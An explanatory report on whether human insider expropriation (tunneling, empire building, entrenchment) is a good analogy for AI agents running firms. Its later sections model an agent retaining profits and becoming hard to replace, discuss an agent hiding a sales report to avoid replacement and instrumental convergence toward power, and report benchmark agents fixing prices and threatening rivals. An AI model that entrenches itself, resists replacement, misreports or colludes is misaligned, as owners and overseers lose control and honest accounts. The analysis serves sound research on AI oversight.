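# Limits of insider expropriation as an analogy for AI agents running firms

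## Insider expropriation and firms run by AI agents

Insider expropriation occurs when the people who control a company take its value at the expense of its other owners. It has happened in rich and poor countries, sometimes through theft but more often through contracts that look ordinary. Since 2025, a few startups have let AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, run small businesses. This raises the question of whether an agent running a firm could expropriate its owners, as some human insiders have. Human cases are the obvious precedent, but how well they apply to AI agents depends on how much distinctly human motives, such as the desire for wealth and the fear of prison, shaped them.

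### Principals, agents and insiders

In the economics of delegation, a principal is a party that delegates a task, and an agent is the party that carries it out with some freedom of action. A landlord who lives abroad is the principal of the local manager who lets the flats. The agency cost is what the principal loses because the agent has different aims and nobody can watch the agent perfectly. If the manager skips weekend viewings and two flats stand empty all winter, the lost rent is an agency cost, though the landlord may not be able to tell from abroad whether the manager or a weak market caused it. Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied the idea to companies in a 1976 paper. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article on how far this theory applies to AI, still treats that paper as the classic work.

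An insider is a person who controls a firm's decisions, as manager or controlling shareholder, without owning all of it, such as a founder who holds 30 percent of the shares and in practice picks the board. Self-dealing is a transaction between the firm and someone who controls it, or a party connected to that person. If the founder has the company rent its offices from the founder's spouse, that is self-dealing even if the rent is fair. Tunneling is the transfer of a firm's assets or profits to those who control it, at the expense of its other investors. Self-dealing at a price that is bad for the firm is one of the usual ways to do it.

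A French case shows how respectable this can look. A family that held the majority of one company set up a second, which it owned outright and which leased warehouse space to the first. The rent moved money from a firm with outside shareholders to one without any. The outside shareholders sued and lost. NBER's *Tunneling Directs Profits to Controlling Shareholders* (2000), a digest of research by Simon Johnson and three fellow economists, reports that the court was not concerned with whether the family had set the price to benefit itself, because it was enough that the warehouse had a legitimate business purpose.

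### What an AI-run firm is in late 2026

Earlier "AI chief executives" were mostly publicity. The spirits company Dictador gave the title to a humanoid robot named Mika, but PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* describes Mika as a decision-support tool in a company whose human executives still made the major decisions. The experiments of 2026 go much further.

Andon Market is a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs, a safety research startup, signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. Andon Market's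 *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to the staff schedule, all made in a single week without prior human approval. Luna also has access to the shop's bank account. It refers broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties to "the Board", apparently people at Andon Labs.

Observers disagree about how much control Luna has over the shop. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has said that the company's agents run real businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An SFGate reporter who visited in September concluded that Luna still needed humans to "rubber stamp" its decisions. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes that report alongside a clerk's remark that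 it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

The shop's one dismissal fits the sceptical account better. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Andon Labs had to tell Luna to look up the attendance policy that Luna had written. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the legal employer of everyone who works at the shop. Most likely, Luna makes the routine commercial decisions alone, while humans keep control of at least some decisions that would be hard to reverse.

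The shop has not made a profit. By September the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the AI tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, is also unprofitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days and token costs that on many days match or exceed revenue. These are business losses, which a shop can make even under an entirely loyal manager. Nobody has suggested that Luna diverted the lost $40,000 for its own purposes.

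Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, bought existing businesses instead of opening one. Its system, Steve-001, is a network of AI agents that now runs three small digital businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue at one has risen by 127.7 percent, revenue at another is still 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to assess. Skyfall's launch announcement describes the second business more favorably, saying that its revenue had fallen for five years and has now stabilized. These numbers are weak evidence so far, because they come from Skyfall itself and Steve-001 had at the time been running two of the businesses for a little over two months and the third for a week.

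Skyfall has drawn the line between agent and owner more explicitly than Andon Labs has. Before Steve acts, a policy engine (software that checks each proposed action against an ordered list of rules) assesses the type of decision, the spending involved and the effect on customers. It then returns one of four results: run the action, run it and notify the owner, request approval, or block it. An owner could, for example, let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 automatically and require human approval for anything larger. The owner keeps control of goals and permissions. Before Skyfall had bought anything, one of its investors, NextView, set out the plan in *Beyond the next word*, which assigns the legal paperwork, initial set-up and taxes to humans, and pricing, growth and operations to the AI.

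Two features of the design make that distinction somewhat less clear. The policy engine applies rules the system has learnt over time as well as rules the owner wrote. Steve also rewrites parts of its own code, although Skyfall says the policy engine governs those changes too.

At present, "an AI agent running a firm" means an agent that sets prices, buys supplies, deals with customers and spends from a budget, mostly without asking permission. A human owner chooses the goal, approves the larger decisions and can take the business back.

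The owner is always a human being or a company. Andon Market's claim to be San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique is marketing. AI agents are not legal persons, so Luna cannot own the merchandise, hold shares or be a party to the lease. Nor could it sit on the board of a Delaware company, because Delaware law, which governs many large American firms, requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). AI agents are "agents" only in the economic sense, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American agency law that Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another.

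Strictly speaking, then, Luna and Steve are not insiders either. Like insiders, they control a firm's daily decisions without fully owning it, but they own none of it. A founder with 30 percent of the shares bears 30 cents of every dollar diverted from the company, while an AI agent has no such stake to deter it.

For now the owners have little exposure, because each built the agent it uses, watches it closely and has modest sums at risk. But Skyfall has set aside $2 million to acquire five more startups, and in September Andon Labs released a research preview of Pion, an agent that other people can use to run their own organizations. Owners who did not build the agent will find it harder to follow what it does.

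### Why the comparison with human insiders arose

In 2019, the economist Robin Hanson addressed a broader version of the question of how much such owners could lose. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a future in which AI systems gradually gain more influence over the world than people have. Hanson took this to be a prediction of enormous agency rents, meaning what agents get from their position beyond the minimum it takes to have them do the work. He pointed out that economists have studied agency failures for decades, that the losses in their models are typically modest, and that nothing in that literature suggests that hiring a more capable agent ruins whoever hires it.

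Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the argument in 2020 and found the literature much less informative than Hanson had. They replied in part that Christiano's scenario does not require unusual rents. Agents could save ordinary rents and use them later, and the resulting harm would not count as an agency cost. For example, models of shirking do not cover a worker who buys a gun with honestly earned wages and shoots the employer.

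Their more damaging point was that in nearly all of the economists' models, the principal knows every action open to the agent and is uncertain only about which one the agent has taken. The models leave out the owner who has never thought of a particular way to lose the company, so the modest losses are partly a product of the assumptions. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party, which is the case that matters most if AI agents become more capable than their owners. They also warned that a small change to the set-up of a model in this field can overturn its conclusion.

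Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce the contracts that parties sign. Carlier and Davidson credited this objection to the researcher Stuart Armstrong but gave it little weight. They reasoned that people would notice if they could not enforce contracts with AI agents, and would stop using the agents. They also thought that competition might hold rents down, because copying an AI is far easier than training another worker, so they did not conclude that losses to AI agents would be large. In their view, the economics of agency gives little evidence in either direction.

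Tunneling at real companies provides evidence about the enforcement assumption. The term comes from formerly communist countries that were moving to market economies, where assets vanished from companies as if through underground tunnels. At some firms, insiders took nearly everything and left outside shareholders with nearly worthless shares. Agency losses can therefore be close to total when nobody enforces owners' rights, even if the agents have no superhuman abilities.

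The record of insider expropriation also weakens the argument that people would stop delegating. Investors have kept putting money into markets where they know insiders divert profits, and NBER observes that they may regard this as part of the risk of doing business there. Those who already hold shares in a company where this happens may be unable to sell them at a decent price.

Enforcement can also fail where courts work well. Johnson and colleagues found routine tunneling in France, Belgium, Germany and Italy, where well-functioning courts approved the deals on specific legal grounds. They argued that judges in these civil law countries keep closely to the written rule, which encourages insiders to design unfair transactions that satisfy its letter. Judges in Britain and the United States have more room to ask whether a deal was fair. An AI agent that is good at satisfying the letter of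 an instruction might do well where judges apply rules literally, but this is conjecture, and the French cases are not evidence for it.

The insiders in all of these cases, however, were people who wanted wealth they could spend or pass on to their children. The comparison may not hold for an AI agent, which might care about finishing its assigned goal, keeping control, or making the organization bigger, and have no use for personal wealth. Such an agent could still cost the owners a great deal, but the defences that owners have built up against human insiders might be designed to prevent the wrong behaviour.

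### A test for safeguards

Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for agency problems (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on AI agents, mainly because the agents make decisions that nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. Safeguards against insiders work in five main ways, each of which rests on a different assumption about the decision-maker's motive.

Some safeguards work by punishing or paying the decision-maker. Prison sentences, fines and share options depend on that person wanting more money and not wanting to lose money or freedom.

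A safeguard can block or undo a transaction whatever the motive behind it. For example, a bank can refuse to release a payment without a second signature, or a court can void the sale of a factory to the founder's cousin. Motive may still matter when someone decides which transactions to review. A rule about sales to relatives, for instance, reflects long experience of people enriching their families.

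Governments also try to close places of refuge, such as secretive banks, anonymous shell companies and courts that refuse to cooperate with foreign ones. This helps against extraction, which means taking value out of the firm for use elsewhere. It helps much less against retention, which means keeping value in the firm under the decision-maker's control instead of paying it to the owners, because the decision-maker doesn't need to hide that money outside the firm.

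Audits, disclosure rules and whistleblower protections make conduct visible. Visibility doesn't stop misconduct by itself, but it can deter a person who fears exposure or alert an owner who is able to step in. Only the deterrent effect depends on how the decision-maker feels about getting caught.

Finally, owners can take back cash and control by insisting on dividends or by replacing whoever runs the firm. Dismissal ends a manager's control, whatever the manager wanted it for. But an agent is hard to dismiss if it has entrenched itself by making itself costly to replace, and an agent that wants to keep control has more reason than most to try this.

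A safeguard is motive-dependent if it works only when the decision-maker wants or fears particular things, such as money or prison. It is motive-independent if it works by making an act impossible, void or reversible, whatever the decision-maker wants. These labels are this text's own, not standard terms in law or economics, and they do not rank safeguards by strength. A $30 limit on automatic refunds is motive-independent because it binds Steve whatever Steve wants, but it would do very little if Steve could rewrite the rule or pay out $290 as ten refunds of $29.

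## What human insiders want and what they need to get it

Some human insiders extract value from the firm to spend or to save for their families. Others keep it in the firm and use it to run a bigger company or to make their own jobs safer. A manager can do both, since expanding the company tends to bring a larger salary. But extracting value and retaining it depend on different conditions.

### Taking value out

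An insider who wants private wealth needs a way to move value out of the firm, a place to keep the proceeds where the other investors cannot claim them, and courts that either accept the deal or have no power over it.

Insiders often take value from a firm by legal means. *Investor protection and corporate governance* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2000) describes insiders who sell the firm's products or assets cheaply to another company they own, which has much the same effect as stealing them. Others take business opportunities that should have gone to the firm, overpay themselves, or give relatives management jobs.

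The French warehouse case is an example of a lost opportunity. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000), the paper behind the NBER digest, describes how the Peronnet family's own company, SCI, borrowed money to build the warehouse and repaid the loan with rent from SARL Peronnet, which had a minority shareholder, SAICO. Once the loan was repaid, the family would own a building that SARL Peronnet's rent had paid for. SAICO argued that the chance to build the warehouse had belonged to SARL Peronnet, and that the family had taken it at the minority's expense.

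Nobody established whether the rent was too high. If a fair rent had been 100,000 francs a year and SCI had charged 130,000, a shareholder with 40 percent of SARL Peronnet would have lost 12,000 francs a year. The company's accounts would have recorded only a payment for storage.

The court ruled against SAICO, holding that renting the warehouse had not harmed SARL Peronnet because the company's sales had grown during the period. It also held that the family could not have acted solely to enrich itself, because SAICO had benefited from this growth. SAICO had almost no chance of winning, because it complained of a missed gain and the court looked for a loss without asking whether the arrangement was fair.

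Johnson and colleagues think the family would have had to show a British or American judge that the lease resembled a deal between strangers, for instance by producing an independent valuation.

SCI was a safe place for the money because SAICO owned no part of it, so the family did not need a secret bank account. An insider who has broken the law needs somewhere safer, since prosecutors and creditors can pursue money into an ordinary local company.

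A Belgian case shows that insiders can keep what they have extracted even when a court is uneasy about it. A French firm, Flambo, controlled a Belgian one, Barro. Barro's minority shareholders complained that Flambo had withdrawn a substantial sum from Barro's accounts without repaying it, diverted a contract with Rank Xerox to itself and used Barro's utilities for free. The court saw nothing wrong in principle with a subsidiary supporting its parent, as long as the subsidiary was not in danger of bankruptcy. It forbade further transfers without judicial review but offered no remedy for the earlier ones.

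### How much an insider takes

*Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2002) models a controlling shareholder who can divert profit before paying dividends. The insider owns a share *a* of the firm and diverts a share *s* of its profit. Diversion is costly because the insider has to set up intermediary companies and take legal risks. In the simplest version of the model, the cost per unit of profit is *ks*²/2, where *k* measures how strongly the law protects outside shareholders. Because *s* is squared, each further slice of profit costs more to divert than the one before. This is plausible because an inflated rent payment is easier to defend in court than taking a whole year's earnings.

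For each unit of profit, the insider therefore maximizes

*a*(1 − *s*) + *s* − *ks*²/2

The first term is the insider's share of the dividends, the second is the diverted money and the third is the cost of diverting it. Diverting one more dollar brings in a dollar, but the insider loses *a* dollars of dividends and pays *ks* dollars in costs. It stops being worthwhile when *ks* equals 1 − *a*, so the insider chooses

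*s* = (1 − *a*)/*k*

Suppose a founder owns 30 percent of a firm that earns 100 a year. The table shows what happens at different levels of legal protection.

| Legal protection (*k*) | Founder diverts | Cost of diverting | Founder ends up with | Outside shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So strong that diversion never pays | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 7 | 10 | 3.5 | 33.5 | 63 |
| 2 | 35 | 12.25 | 42.25 | 45.5 |
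| 0.7 | 100 | 35 | 65 | 0 |

At *k* = 2, the outside shareholders get 24.5 less than they would under an honest founder. The founder gains only half of that and spends the other half on expenses such as lawyers and shell companies. At *k* = 0.7 or below, the founder takes everything, as insiders did at some firms in the formerly communist countries. A larger stake reduces diversion, because more of the diverted money would have been the founder's anyway. If the founder owned 60 percent, diversion at *k* = 2 would fall from 35 to 20.

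La Porta and colleagues tested the model on 539 large firms with controlling shareholders in 27 wealthy economies. They could not observe diversion directly, so they used Tobin's *q*, which compares the market value of a firm's assets with the cost of replacing them (in practice, their value in the accounts). If investors expect an insider to divert profits, they should pay less for the shares, which would lower *q*.

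The median common law country had a *q* of 1.37, against 1.20 for the median civil law country. The common law group includes Britain and the United States. After the economists allowed for sales growth and ownership, the gap was about 0.28. This supports the claim that legal protection matters, but only indirectly, and countries with different legal traditions also differ in other ways that affect share prices.

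The evidence on ownership is weaker. When the controlling shareholder's stake rose from 20 to 30 percent, *q* rose by only 0.026 in civil law countries and 0.016 in common law countries, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) found that among 371 large American firms, value rose with the board's stake at first, then fell, and finally rose slightly. One likely reason is that a bigger stake gives insiders more to lose from diversion but also makes them harder to remove. The diversion model leaves out the second effect because its insider has full control at any level of ownership.

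An AI agent owns no shares, so *a* is zero, and the formula gives diversion of 50 at *k* = 2 and about 14 at *k* = 7, more than the founder takes in either case. But this would be a poor forecast for most AI agents, because the formula assumes that a diverted dollar is worth a dollar to whoever diverts it. If an agent cannot spend the money and does not want it, the second term is zero, and the agent has no reason to incur the costs in the third.

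### Keeping value in

Johnson and colleagues define tunneling narrowly, so it does not include investing too much or fighting off a takeover that would have made the shareholders richer. Courts also treat these decisions differently from tunneling. Directors have a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to profit at the company's expense, and a duty of care, which requires them to act as a prudent person would. Judges usually defer to directors who have no conflict of interest, under the business judgment rule. In the United States, this rule protects empire building, meaning expansion that benefits the managers more than the shareholders. American judges who would have questioned the Peronnets' lease would probably not interfere with a manager who spent the same money on an unnecessary new division.

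As the law gets better at preventing extraction, decisions like that one make up more of the remaining problem. La Porta and colleagues observed in their 2000 article that where investors have very good legal protection, the most insiders can do is overpay themselves, employ relatives and undertake some wasteful projects.

Economists were writing about such managers long before the term "tunneling" existed. In the late 1950s William Baumol proposed that large firms try to maximize sales revenue rather than profit. He had noticed that when he asked managers how business was, they told him about sales. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces the final form of the theory to Baumol's letters with John Kenneth Galbraith. Galbraith objected that in Baumol's draft, firms cared most about sales when they set prices and most about profits when they invested.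 Baumol admitted that sales and profit could not both come first. He suggested that managers push sales as high as they can while keeping profit above some acceptable minimum.

For example, a company could earn 100 a year on sales of 800, or 60 on sales of 1,000. If its shareholders will accept any profit above 50, Baumol's manager chooses the higher sales. The shareholders lose 40 a year, although nobody has taken the money. The manager gets a larger organization to run and probably better pay, because Baumol thought executive salaries depended more directly on a company's size than on its profit.

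Robin Marris developed the idea in the 1960s. In his account, managers want the firm's capital to grow as fast as possible, and retained earnings are an obvious way to finance that growth. The risk of a takeover limits how far they can pursue it. Carl Kaysen concluded that such managers would generally pay lower dividends than managers who maximize profit.

Galbraith's later theory emphasized control more. He thought the managers and specialists who jointly run a large corporation care above all about their autonomy. Losses or poor earnings threaten it because they give outsiders a reason to interfere. Beyond a certain point, however, higher profits add almost nothing to the group's independence and mostly benefit shareholders, so the group pursues growth instead. In this respect, Galbraith's managers are closer to a control-seeking AI agent than the Peronnets are, though they also enjoy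 the salaries and promotions that growth brings.

These theories were plausible but came with little measurement. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen 1986) gave a clearer account of where to look for the problem. It defines free cash flow as the cash left over after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. A firm that generates 100 in cash and whose good projects cost only 40 has a free cash flow of 60. Shareholders would like that 60, but managers have reasons to keep it. Paying it out shrinks the resources they control, and they may then have to raise money for their next project from investors, who will ask questions about it.

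Jensen cites Gordon Donaldson's study of 12 large American companies. Donaldson concluded that their managers were maximizing "corporate wealth" rather than the value of the firm. By corporate wealth he meant the total purchasing power, including credit as well as cash, that management could use for its own strategic purposes.

Jensen's main evidence comes from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies became very rich while demand for their product was falling. By 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion. Jensen argues that the industry needed to shrink, but managers kept spending on exploration and development. One analyst estimated that each dollar spent this way produced future cash worth from under 60 cents to 90 cents. Companies also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil acquired a retailer and Exxon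 an office equipment maker. Jensen counts the industry's purchases among the least successful of the decade.

Low returns alone do not show that the managers wanted to build empires, since they might have expected oil prices to keep rising. Jensen himself blames some of the failed acquisitions on bad luck. But between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's shares tended to fall when it announced more spending on exploration and rise when it announced less. In other industries, announcements of higher investment had the opposite effect. This is harder to explain as an honest mistake that everyone shared, because investors apparently thought the money was worth more outside the oil companies, and the managers kept it anyway. The evidence covers only one industry in unusual circumstances, though, so it does not show how common such managers are.

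### Becoming hard to replace

A manager who displeases the shareholders risks dismissal. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) explains how a manager can reduce this risk by spending the shareholders' money. In its example, a railroad has a lot of spare cash, and its chief executive is the best person available to run railroads. The shareholders would be better off with a dividend, but the chief executive upgrades the railroad instead, because a bigger railroad needs a good railroad manager more.

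Suppose the chief executive could earn 10 percent more from any stretch of track than the best replacement could. If the replacement would earn 50 a year from the existing network, keeping the chief executive is worth 5 a year to the shareholders. After an expansion that doubles the network, keeping the chief executive is worth 10 a year. This is true even if the expansion never earns back its cost, because the money is already spent and the board can only choose who would best run the larger railroad.

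The same point holds in the formal model for any level of investment. Let *I* be the amount of investment, *p* its price per unit and *B*(*I*) the operating profit it produces per unit of managerial ability. If the chief executive's ability is *α*, the firm is worth *αB*(*I*) − *pI*. Shareholders want investment to stop when the last unit adds no more profit than it costs. But the chief executive's bargaining power depends on (*α* − *α*′)*B*(*I*), where *α*′ is the replacement's ability. This expression does not include the cost of the investment, and it keeps growing past the point where shareholders would stop. In the basic model, only the chief executive's own shareholding limits the overinvestment, because it makes the chief executive bear part of the loss.

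Some kinds of spending entrench a manager better than others. Hiring more staff does little, because a successor can dismiss them. A specialized plant that nobody else can operate well entrenches the manager much more, especially if the firm could resell it only at a heavy loss. Informal promises also help, because employees, suppliers or customers who trust the manager personally may leave if the manager does. Shleifer and Vishny mention the film director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop working with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left. People in junior jobs can entrench themselves too, as when a secretary creates a filing system that nobody else understands.

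Shleifer and Vishny deliberately leave open what managers ultimately want, which might be money, fame or the perks of the job. A secure position helps them get any of these. Entrenchment therefore carries over to AI agents more easily than tunneling does, since an agent that wants only to finish its assigned task cannot finish it after the owners have replaced it. However, the version of the model that links entrenchment to higher pay assumes a manager who wants to be paid.

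The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Companies often lose market value when they announce acquisitions, and researchers have found that share prices can jump when an executive dies suddenly. The jump makes sense if the executive had become too costly to dismiss and was using that position to take more from shareholders. But Shleifer and Vishny admit that they cannot easily rule out the simpler explanation that managers buy railroads because they like them. Both motives lead to the same purchases, so an owner who sees only the purchases cannot tell which motive is behind them.

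### Managers who prefer a quiet life

If managers normally wanted to build empires, companies should grow when managers have less to fear from shareholders. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested this by studying laws that hindered hostile takeovers (purchases of a company against its management's wishes). Thirty American states passed such laws between 1985 and 1991. The laws typically blocked certain deals between a buyer and its target for three to five years unless the target's board had agreed beforehand, which made many takeovers hard to finance.

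Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare factories in the same local economy whose parent companies were subject to different laws. If one New York factory belonged to a company incorporated in Delaware and another to a company incorporated in California, Delaware's 1988 law protected only the first company's managers. The study used more than 220,000 yearly observations of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995 to compare factories before and after the laws.

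The protected companies did not grow. The chance that they would shut or sell a plant in a given year fell by about two percentage points, from an average of around 9 percent. The chance that a plant was newly built or bought fell by a similar amount, from an average of 6 or 7 percent, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. Wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for white-collar workers. Productivity fell, and the return on capital dropped by about 0.8 percentage points.

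Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager wants a quiet life. Closing a factory means confronting a union, and opening one means finding a good project and perhaps learning a new industry. A protected manager can avoid both and pay higher wages to avoid conflict with workers. The only sign of empire building was in head offices and similar establishments, where employment rose by roughly a tenth.

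This is stronger evidence about managers in general than Jensen's, because it compares similar plants and does not depend on one troubled industry. But the rise in production workers' wages was no longer statistically significant when the comparison included only states that eventually passed a law. Managers might also avoid new projects because they fear that failure would reveal a lack of ability, which would look the same in the data as a wish for peace. The results can be reconciled with the oil industry's record, because studies of acquisitions find the managers who like to acquire companies, while Bertrand and Mullainathan's results describe the average manager, who apparently does not.

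Removing the same constraint from different managers can leave an owner with an overgrown company or a stagnant one. Economists know human tastes fairly well, but most of the theories still predicted the wrong result for the average firm.

### An agent that values only the resources it controls

The managers in these studies still wanted salaries, and many owned some shares. An AI agent might care about neither. The following illustration, devised for this report, describes an agent whose only aim is to control as many resources as possible. It is not evidence that any existing agent has this aim.

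Suppose the agent runs a firm with a yearly profit of *R*. It retains a share *r* and pays the rest to the owners. The more it retains, the more likely the owners are to remove it. Let the chance of removal be *mr*²/2, where *m* measures the owners' readiness to act. At *m* = 1, owners who received nothing at all would remove the agent half the time. Let *V* be the value that the agent puts on staying in charge. It then maximizes

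*rR* − *V* × *mr*²/2

Retaining a little more brings the agent *R* per unit of *r* and costs it *mVr* in added risk. These are equal when

*r* = *R*/(*mV*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the agent keeps everything. The next table again uses a profit of 100 and sets *V* at 400.

| Owners' readiness to act (*m*) | Agent retains | Owners receive | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 3.1% |
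| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 6.25% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 0 | 12.5% |

The insider's stake, *a*, and the strength of legal protection, *k*, do not appear in the formula. Giving this agent shares would change nothing, because it has no use for money that leaves the firm. Stricter law on self-dealing would not help either, because a firm that keeps its own profit makes no transaction with another party. Raising *k* from 2 to 7 gave the founder's outside shareholders an extra 17.5 a year, but it would give this agent's owners nothing.

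An agent that strongly wants to keep control might pay generous dividends, because it has more to lose from annoying the owners. If *V*, the value it puts on staying, were 800 instead of 400, it would retain half as much at *m* = 1. If *V* were only 100, it would keep everything at *m* = 1, and the owners would have to remove it, because threatening to do so would not change its behavior.

The generous agent is safe only as long as it cannot influence *m*. After allowing for the risk of removal, the agent's best result is worth *R*²/(2*mV*), which is 12.5 at *m* = 1 and 50 at *m* = 0.25. It would therefore gain from giving up anything less than 37.5 to lower *m* from 1 to 0.25, making the owners slower to act. Shleifer and Vishny's railroad manager does something similar by expanding the network. An AI agent might do it by running the business through software that only it understands, much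 as the secretary does with the filing system.

The illustration treats each year separately, but an agent that retained profit for ten years would control a much larger firm and would presumably value its position more. It also assumes that the owners' reaction depends on how much the agent retains. In practice, they might accept heavy retention for years if the agent described it as investment, as shareholders of fast-growing companies often do for good reasons. Both simplifications probably make the agent look like less of a problem than it would be.

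### What the owners can still recover

The owners can recover retained money because it still belongs to their firm. If the agent leaves all 100 in the company's bank account, the owners can replace the agent and pay themselves 100. By contrast, SAICO had no claim on the Peronnets' warehouse company, and Barro's minority shareholders got nothing back for past transfers. Even if a court took back the founder's proceeds at *k* = 2, it would recover only 22.75 of the 35, because the founder spent the rest on getting the money out.

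Recovery can be worth a great deal. When takeovers, or the threat of them, made managers at the oil companies pay out cash and cut exploration, shareholders gained more than $17 billion from three mergers alone. At Phillips, Unocal and Arco, which restructured without a takeover, shareholders gained between 20 and 35 percent of the companies' market value. Part of these gains came from preventing future waste, so the gains overstate how much of the retained money was still there.

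The companies had already spent some of the money on exploration. If each dollar invested produced 60 cents of value, owners who regained control of a firm that had invested its full profit of 100 would recover 60. They might recover less if the firm had invested in a specialized plant with no other buyer, and an agent that wants to keep its position has a reason to prefer such investments. If an owner leaves such an agent in charge for several years, the firm may still own everything it paid for, but nobody else may be able to run it.

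## Establishing what the AI agent is pursuing

Owners find it hard to infer a human manager's motives from the manager's decisions. Inferring an AI agent's aims is harder, because they may not be aims that people have. For an owner's purposes, an agent's aim is the outcome that best predicts what it will do in a new situation, whether or not it has anything like desires.

### The candidates

Suppose an agent runs a small bookshop and is instructed to end the year with as much money in the bank as possible. The shop loses $2,000 a month. In June a chain offers $50,000 for the stock and the lease, which is more than the owner could hope to make by keeping the shop open. The agent's reaction would depend on its aim.

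| Aim | Likely reaction to the offer | Innocent explanation for similar conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The assigned target, taken literally | Recommends the sale, but pays suppliers late so that the December balance looks better | The suppliers agreed to wait |
| Continued operation or control | Plays down the offer, or signs contracts that put the buyer off | The agent honestly expects sales to recover |
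| Growth of the organization | Spends the remaining cash on a second shop | The agent is too optimistic about the second shop |
| More computing power for itself | Asks for a larger AI budget before it will give advice | The decision really does need more analysis |
| Moral objections of its own | Negotiates badly because the chain mistreats its staff | The agent is a poor negotiator |
| No stable aim | Accepts or refuses depending on how the chain words its email | The wording contained relevant information |

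If the bookshop were profitable and nobody wanted to buy it, most of these differences would disappear. An agent that wanted profit and an agent that wanted control would both keep the shop open and build up cash. An assessor therefore learns most from situations in which the aims conflict, and few of the trials so far have created such situations.

### Why control might matter to almost any agent

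AI researchers have long expected agents to seek control and resources even if they did not value them for their own sake. Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom called it instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The claim is that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. The bookshop agent cannot raise the December balance if the owner replaces it in July, and extra cash gives it more ways to raise the balance.

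*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a version of this for simplified environments. The intuition comes from counting outcomes. Suppose switching the agent off leads to one outcome, staying on leaves nine others within reach, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the one the agent values most. Then the agent does better by staying on nine times out of ten. The proof covers agents that choose perfectly and have goals drawn more or less at random, but real models choose far from perfectly and developers do not pick their goals at random.

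Whether it makes sense for an agent to resist replacement also depends on the risks of resisting. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 100 and sees a 20 percent chance that the owner will replace it and drop the task before it finishes, giving an expected value of 80. Hiding an unflattering sales report could cut that chance to 5 percent and raise the expected value to 95. But if the owner would remove the agent immediately on discovering this, hiding the report is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below about 16 percent. If a successor would finish the task just as well, an agent that cares only about the task has no reason to resist.

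Instrumental convergence is therefore a prediction about capable agents that plan far ahead and can resist easily, not an observation about Luna or Steve. The agent in the retention illustration valued control for its own sake, but an agent that merely found control useful would behave the same way until its task was done.

### A year of simulated vending

Most public evidence about how AI agents handle a firm's money comes from vending machines, nearly all of them simulated. Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, designed Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its average result over five runs. TechFeed reports that each run starts with $500 and takes between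 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. Several agents sell at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know their rivals are AIs, but pseudonyms hide which model runs each machine.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, averaged just over $8,000 in the solo test, and Futurism puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. Two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, did worse than Opus 4.7. Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports this figure as the competition result, but TechFeed attributes it to the solo test. TechFeed reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena with about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had about $3,200.

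Agents in the Arena often tried to fix prices. In its system card for Opus 4.6 (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic describes how the model told one rival that it was already coordinating with another to charge $2.50 for soda and snacks and $3.00 for water. It invited the rival to do the same. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined such a scheme and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. When other agents undercut the agreed prices, it often threatened them with a price war.

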